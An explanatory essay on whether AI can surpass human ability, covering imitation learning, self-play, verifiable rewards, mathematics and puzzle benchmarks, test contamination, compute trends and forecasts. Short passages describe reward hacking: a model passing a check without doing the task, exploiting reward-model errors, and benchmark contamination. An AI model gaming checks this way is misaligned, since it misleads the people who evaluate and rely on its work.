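Chess programs far exceed people by searching through possible moves, but language models learn mostly from what people have written, which could keep them from surpassing people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a reasoning model, warns that training a model to copy human thought leaves its performance "inherently capped" by the examples people provide. Researchers have found several ways past that cap.

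### Averaging out mistakes

A model that imitates many people doesn't have to repeat the mistakes of any one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three small language models on games from a database of about a billion played on the website Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, and the models were never given the rules or shown a board.

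The first two models reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500. The first was rated about 450 points above the best players it had learned from, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93 percent against them. The third model did no better than the players it had copied.

To see how this can happen, suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the right move and the other 60 percent split evenly among six different blunders. A faithful imitator plays the right move 40 percent of the time. But the right move is also the most common one, so a model that always picks the most common move is always right. Programmers control this with a setting called temperature, τ. They raise each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the right move gets

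0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) ≈ 73 percent

Zhang and colleagues got their best results at τ = 0.001, where the model nearly always plays its top choice. They also proved that if all the experts face the same positions equally often, faithful imitation can't beat the best expert, because the average of the players' results can't be higher than the best player's. The improvement over the best expert in their setting therefore has to come from the vote.

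A vote doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake. Players in the 1500 group varied less in their moves, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model gained nothing. They also caution that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied averaging with invented facts, which a model could not already know. They trained a model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20 percent of the facts right and made errors independently of the others. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions about these facts correctly.

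They describe two further ways a model can outdo the people it learns from. People tend to write about what they know, so a model learns law mostly from people who know some law, and cryptography mostly from people who know some cryptography. It can therefore be good at both, which hardly any person is. A model can also combine facts that different people hold. If one person knows who wrote a song and another knows where that songwriter was born, a model that has learned from both might work out where the song's writer was born, which neither person could do alone. This is closer to discovery, but people still had to supply all the facts.

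### Learning from itself

AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go from the rules alone, had no human examples to be capped by. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain where its lessons came from. The program's network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these guesses to explore 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually leads to better moves than the network's first guess. Apart from a small extra term that keeps the adjustable numbers from growing too large, training reduces the error

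(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's first guess at its probability and π is the probability after the search. The first part teaches the network to judge positions, and the second teaches it to see at a glance what it previously had to search for. The next search starts from better guesses and therefore finds better moves.

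So AlphaGo Zero's network always learns from a version of itself that has time to look ahead. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739.

Silver and colleagues also tested the value of human examples by training a second network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to understand "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early.

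In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar methods would work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding. Their method relies on Go having fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming have something like a winner too, since a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run a piece of code against a set of tests. DeepSeek took a language model that had learned from text and gave it problems of this kind. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for a simple layout, and left the reasoning in between unconstrained. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received the score

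A = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so right answers score about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so this method helps only with problems the model already solves occasionally.

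DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. Both of these later scores are well above the average human entrant's, though the best entrants solve every problem. During training the model began to write longer answers and go back over its own steps without being shown how. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

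### Where checking runs out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the subjects in which a program can check answers. Even in these subjects, a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. If the only test of a sorting program is to sort 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass. A right answer can also follow bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes how to detect this by cutting the written reasoning short at different points and seeing whether the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding answers alone isn't enough to make the reasoning matter to the answer.

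Much of what people want from a machine has no correct answer to compare with. For example, nobody can write a program that checks whether a letter of condolence is kind. Training for such open-ended work therefore depends on human judgement again. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the reward model is an approximation and that the network in training can learn to exploit its errors. DeepSeek found that training with preference rewards for too many steps could lead to this, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage.

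Skill at tasks with checkable answers might carry over to everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, tested this by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring its responses.

| | Mathematics and science | Open-ended conversation |
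|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39 | 15 |
| Checked mathematics answers | 45 | 47 |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 46 | 70 |

The gains from mathematics training carried over substantially, but not fully, to conversation. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, did no better at conversation. Yin and colleagues had a separate model judge the conversations and used only small models, so the results may differ for the largest systems. If the pattern holds, machines should surpass people soonest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

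### Mathematics with known answers

The recent gains are clearest in mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test of 50 research-level problems, some of which could take an expert weeks to solve. The professional mathematicians who wrote the problems know the answers but haven't published them. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving six of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring, or 13 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in 2026.

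In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98 percent. The consultancy noze gives the score as 97.6 percent in its own *GPT-6 Astra*, which matches 40 out of 41. Systems-analysis.ru reports that a corrected version of the test, which Epoch released in June, has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 that are not. The earlier scores are for the old version, so the comparison isn't exact, but corrections to some of the problems can't account for a rise this large.

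Nobody has a human score for the whole of Tier 4. The closest comparison is a 2025 contest in which Epoch gave teams of four or five mathematicians and students four and a half hours to work on easier FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and all the teams together solved 35 percent. Mathematicians specialise, so probably no single person could match Astra across all of Tier 4. But each problem already had a human solution, since somebody had to know the answer. Astra's score shows that it has greater breadth, and probably greater speed, than any one mathematician, but not that it can solve problems that people as a group can't.

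### Problems nobody had solved

Tests on open problems address that directly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Epoch AI counts 652 of them as still unsolved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 that were open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones. To solve one, an AI system can spend up to $300 and has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

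Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. Because the human score is zero by design and $300 would pay for only a few hours of a mathematician's time, that is a better result than 3 percent would be on an ordinary exam. The 66 unsolved problems also show that scoring nearly 100 percent on questions with known answers is still a long way from being able to settle whatever mathematicians ask.

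AI companies have announced many other solutions, and outsiders have checked them to very different degrees. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution and planned to publish it. Three other models later solved the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected if any single link breaks, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed proof of a conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, along with "candidate refutations" of a well-known hypothesis about how hard satisfiability is. Other people still need to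 check these arguments.

The largest batch came in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to the technology site TNW. Many include Lean proofs, which anyone with a computer can recheck, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Refereeing one difficult paper often takes months, so for now 722 is a count of claims, not confirmed discoveries.

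### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to François Chollet's grid puzzles, tests how well a system learns something new. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that a system has to explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. MindStudio points out that the score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people, so finishing a game with many wasted actions earns less than finishing it efficiently. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent.

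In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. Astra's run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

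TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Better memory therefore helped far more than extra thinking. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the other harness.

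The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7 percent is the fair figure for comparing models. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing machines with people, because people also remember their earlier thinking as they play. OpenAI had argued in July that the official set-up understated its models for this reason. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and that it wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it invented. In these small games, at least, it learned new rules more efficiently than most of the people tested.

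### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that machines would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results make it hard to argue that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion in general. But they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving money to a cause need not go against the donor's interests.

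People were still better than language models at forecasting when the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its ForecastBench test in October 2025. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, had an average squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 result doesn't show who is ahead now. Models could catch up without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

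### Research and long projects

Machines look weaker when the work is long and nobody has fixed in advance what counts as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

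This is consistent with how developers train these systems, since it is easier to check that an experiment runs than to judge whether it answers an interesting question. Two projects are a very small sample, though, and human researchers also produce much work that their peers reject. The original authors knew the questions better than anyone, but they may also have preferred their own approach.

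Longer tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more time to make mistakes. If an agent makes a serious mistake once every eight hours on average, at random times, its chance of working for 40 hours without one is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. Success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

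Agents have nevertheless completed some very large projects. Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The new program should do whatever the old one did, so an agent can find many of its mistakes by comparing the two. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine-written code often causes trouble when there is no such check. They say the models take too little account of how a whole system fits together, which makes the system more expensive to maintain, and they link the failures at Amazon in March 2026 to such code. But they describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

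The philosopher Susan Schneider calls a system a "savant" if it is far better than people in some areas and far worse in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adopts the idea and predicts such mixtures even within a single subject. Current models fit this description well. Such a system could surpass people at much important work without its abilities ever resembling a person's.

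### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that test scores show general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that people selected from SWE-bench and checked. Top systems were scoring nearly 80 percent on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. It found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

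Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while leaked solutions, known as benchmark contamination, make it look better. The 82 flawed problems are 16 percent of the set, so a perfect programmer might score as low as 84 percent. The surest way to pass an unfair test is to have seen the solution it expects, so a rise from 80 to 90 percent could reflect memory more than skill.

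Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit leaks. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it when it came out in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on the older test. They recognise that some of the difference is due to longer and harder tasks. Later models have done much better on SWE-bench Pro.

They find similar problems with other kinds of test:

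- **Multiple-choice exams.** In one study, researchers hid a wrong option from a question, and some commercial models could guess what it was. There are many possible wrong answers, so a model that names the right wrong one has probably seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method detects contamination reliably in all settings.
- **Judgement by other models.** Models that grade answers tend to favour long ones and to be swayed by citations and formatting.
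- **Popular votes.** On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best score. If 20 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the best of them will on average come out about 19 points too high.

They attribute all this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Even careful test-makers make mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults in two problems that had affected earlier scores, and one of the faults was in Epoch's grading program.

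At one point Landgrebe and Smith write as if leaked data explained good scores in general. That goes beyond their evidence, and elsewhere in the paper they say that not every high score is contaminated, only that contamination can rarely be ruled out. They also write that it would be a mistake to think that the evidence from benchmarks "vindicates our impossibility thesis". In their view, the audits weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but don't support the claim that machines could never have it.

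### What leaks can explain

Contamination could explain much of the high scores on old public tests, including SWE-bench Verified and many multiple-choice exams. It may also explain some of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software. According to noze, Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent on a version without historical vulnerabilities, though new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit.

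FrontierMath is a better test of the suspicion, because OpenAI paid for it and had access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems OpenAI could see with results on those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 that it couldn't, the opposite of what leaks would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra, but Astra missed only one problem, so if Epoch still withholds about as many as before, Astra must have solved nearly all of those too.

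Leaks also probably don't explain the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the games in the scored set aren't public. Developers can still prepare their models on similar games, however. Leaks can't explain AlphaGo Zero's victories, because it was trained without any human games.

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but a problem is sometimes listed as "open" only because the person keeping the list doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who keeps the list of those problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about, so it had done a useful literature search rather than solved the problems itself. A Lean proof doesn't remove the risk of mistaking a known result for a new one, because Lean can confirm only that a proof is correct. Experts in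 the field can usually tell whether a solution is new, so it matters that the person who set the problem confirmed GPT-5.4 Pro's solution.

Landgrebe and Smith's review covers software tests, exams and votes, but doesn't discuss solutions to open problems. Compared with benchmark scores, such solutions are much stronger evidence that machines can go beyond what people have already worked out. Landgrebe and Smith could accept this evidence and keep their impossibility claim, which is about open environments.

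## Could superhuman intelligence be possible and still out of reach?

A person can reject every argument that superhuman machines are impossible and still doubt that anyone will build one. Similarly, the Sun shows that physics allows fusion, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still don't sell electricity from it. For intelligence, the working example is the human brain, and people often argue that because evolution produced brains, making another one can't be too hard.

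### The argument from evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of this argument.

In one version, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons alive at any time at roughly 10²⁵, mostly in insects and other small animals. Simulating a billion years of them in a single year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take

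10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

or about 4 billion trillion Blackwell Ultra chips. Engineers could skip much of this, because most of evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether the saving would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubted it would be enough.

The other version is only that a problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it. This assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Suppose that intelligence arises on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders about the odds must still live on one of those planets, so they would find that evolution had produced intelligence there, however unlikely that was.

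Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect hides. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence favours theories on which there are many observers like her. If easy and hard evolution of intelligence seemed equally likely at first, her existence would make easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times likelier than hard evolution, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Many people find that suspicious. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding herself on one is no evidence of how easily it evolves.

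Observers can still learn from facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. They had to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they didn't have to find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever separately too. Evolution therefore probably doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. The luck could have come earlier, since all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, or later, since only humans reached human-level intelligence.

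Timing helps as well. Call a step "hard" if it would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets that succeed anyway, the chance of finishing n hard steps within a fraction f of the habitable period is about fⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion years out of perhaps 5.6 billion, so f is 0.80. With seven hard steps the chance of finishing this early is 21 percent, but with a hundred it is less than one in a billion. The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. (The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the dates. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people would probably have appeared much earlier, so he thought it usually takes far longer than a planet has.)

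Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not defeat it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses the case as an example of why even widely cited arguments for feasibility need careful checking. The argument from evolution also needs separate evidence that engineers are at least as good as evolution was at finding designs for intelligence. It supports only human-level intelligence, because evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than humans. Today's machines are more direct evidence than the fossil record, both of what engineers can do and of whether intelligence can exceed the human level.

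### Three trends and what could stop them

Genewein and colleagues base their expectations on three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together they give the growth of effective compute:

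1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year, which compounds to 100,000-fold over five years. Because the factors are multiplied together, uncertainty in one carries through to the total. Some estimates put the yearly gain from algorithms at sixfold rather than threefold, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold a year. A moderate sceptic can accept all of these figures as a description of past growth and still doubt that the trends will last.

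Investment has the clearest limit. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips, up 77 percent from the year before. If that sum grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach $28 trillion in 2030, close to what the United States produces in a year. Spending growth has to slow soon unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

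Electricity would become a limit a little later. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The United States generates about 500 times as much on average. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch estimated that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, and that power and chip supply would be the tightest limits.

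Human writing could run short first. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion word-pieces, or 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a model trained on 20 times as much text should use about 400 times as much computation. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so at that rate they would need all of this text in a little over four years, around 2028. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate themselves. This already works well where a program can check the answers, but much less is known about how well it can work elsewhere.

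Research also gets harder as a field matures. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI algorithms have improved quickly so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. But AI companies also hired many more researchers and bought much more computing power for experiments during those years.

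### "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for making large models run on cheap hardware, thinks the limits are very close. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) starts from the fact that a chip has to move numbers as well as calculate with them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with fetching numbers from memory, so a chip can calculate far faster than its memory can supply numbers.

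Dettmers says that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once. For example, they cut the binary digits in each number from 16 to 8 and then to 4. Four binary digits can represent only 16 values, so manufacturers can't cut much further. He thinks steady progress always requires exponentially growing resources, and that better GPUs used to hide this. Without them, he expected scaling to last one or perhaps two more years. A superintelligence would need the same growing resources, so he expects it to fill gaps in what people can do but not to set off runaway progress.

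His definition of AGI is also stricter than most because it includes physical work, and he thinks data for training robots are too expensive to collect. (In January 2026 he wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of the essay's text from his dictation.)

Dan Fu of the company Together AI replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that the models of the time had been trained on older chips. Both points are fair, but they only postpone the problem. Even using the chips' full capacity would bring a fivefold gain, equal to about eight months of progress at a rate of tenfold a year.

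The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* but agreed on much. Fu said AI agents could now help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used, and Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

Genewein's arithmetic is a stronger reply. If chips never improved again, effective compute would still grow by 1 × 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year until the other trends slowed. So Dettmers also needs algorithmic progress to stall, and he argues that it will because the transformer, the standard design for language models, is close to the physical optimum. But according to Genewein and colleagues, most of the gains have come from many small changes rather than from new designs. Dettmers also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, which looks wrong so far given how much scores on FrontierMath's hardest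 tier rose in 2026. His forecast about scaling runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge.

### From computing power to ability

More effective compute matters only if it makes machines more capable, and nobody yet knows how much more capable it will make them. The table shows how ability would grow if effective compute increased tenfold each year, assuming either that ability rises in proportion to compute or that it rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds one unit.

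| Years from now | Effective compute | Ability, if proportional | Ability, if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 6 |

In the logarithmic case, raising ability from 6 to 12 would take another million-fold increase in compute. That would take six years if compute grows tenfold a year, or 20 years if it doubles each year. In the proportional case, doubling ability would take one year even at the slower rate. The moderate sceptic's position is therefore strongest if ability grows logarithmically with compute and compute growth slows.

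It is hard to say which case is real, because ability has no natural unit. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to a straight line. Both measures cover largely the same models, yet progress looks exponential on one and linear on the other. Even a linear rise could take machines past people if the human level is only a few years' worth of points away.

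Cheaper computing could help produce a superintelligence even if individual AI systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues argue that very large numbers of copies working together can amount to a superintelligence, and lower costs would allow more copies to run. They expect the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years.

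### When AI speeds up AI research

If research gets harder, machines that do research could make up for it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show why such machines wouldn't automatically cause one. They study a weaker possibility, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power.

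Their model uses elasticities. The elasticity of one thing with respect to another is the percentage by which the first rises when the second rises by 1 percent. Write A for the efficiency of AI algorithms, C for the ability of AI systems, and P for the amount by which A improves each year. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(elasticity of P to A) + (elasticity of C to A) × (elasticity of P to C) > 1

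The first term describes how earlier discoveries affect the search for new ones, and it is well below 1 in most industries. The product describes the new loop, in which better algorithms make machines more capable, and those machines then find better algorithms.

Suppose the first term is 0.5 and the elasticity of C to A is 0.8. If the elasticity of P to C is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent longer than the last. If that elasticity is 0.8 instead, the total is 1.14, and each doubling takes about 9 percent less time than the last. In theory, infinitely many of these shrinking intervals would fit into about 11 times the length of the first, though in reality something would run out long before then.

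The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2024 that believers in an intelligence explosion assume too much about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are finite. He added that performance in areas such as chess has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Each point is a reason to expect the total in the formula to be below 1, or to fall below it eventually. They are weaker reasons to think superintelligence will never arrive, because progress at a steady pace could also produce it.

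The companies report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The February and August figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

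If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported productivity gains to make a rough estimate of how much advances in AI make AI research more productive. They calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 percent, which is still too low to meet that threshold but would multiply productivity by 3.3 in a year when the index rises 14 points. At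 15 percent a point, productivity would rise by a factor of 7.1 in the same year.

They say the 9 percent has been rising, and stress how uncertain their data and model are. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They also can't rule out that AI will become very good at the narrow job of improving AI without improving as much at anything else.

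Others expect quite different results from the same loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ran a simple simulation in which machines do all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, but the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has achieved. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear, because adding agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

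### What experts expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its expert panel. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For this question, AGI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

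The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. If there is an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of having it by 2050 is only about 40 percent. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and those answers gave a 50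 percent chance by 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people think of separate chores when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a novelist when they read "occupation". People also tend to give later forecasts when asked for the chance of something happening within a given number of years than when asked for the year when the chance reaches 50 percent.

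The AI Impacts date of 2047 is close to the panel's 2050 partly by coincidence. The AI Impacts question includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel's question excludes mainly physical jobs and assumes that AGI arrives this century. Opinions also change quickly. AI Impacts asked the same question about tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the 50 percent date moved from 2060 to 2047.

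Neither survey's main question is about superintelligence, but AI Impacts also asked about the feedback loop. It described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About half of the researchers who answered gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.
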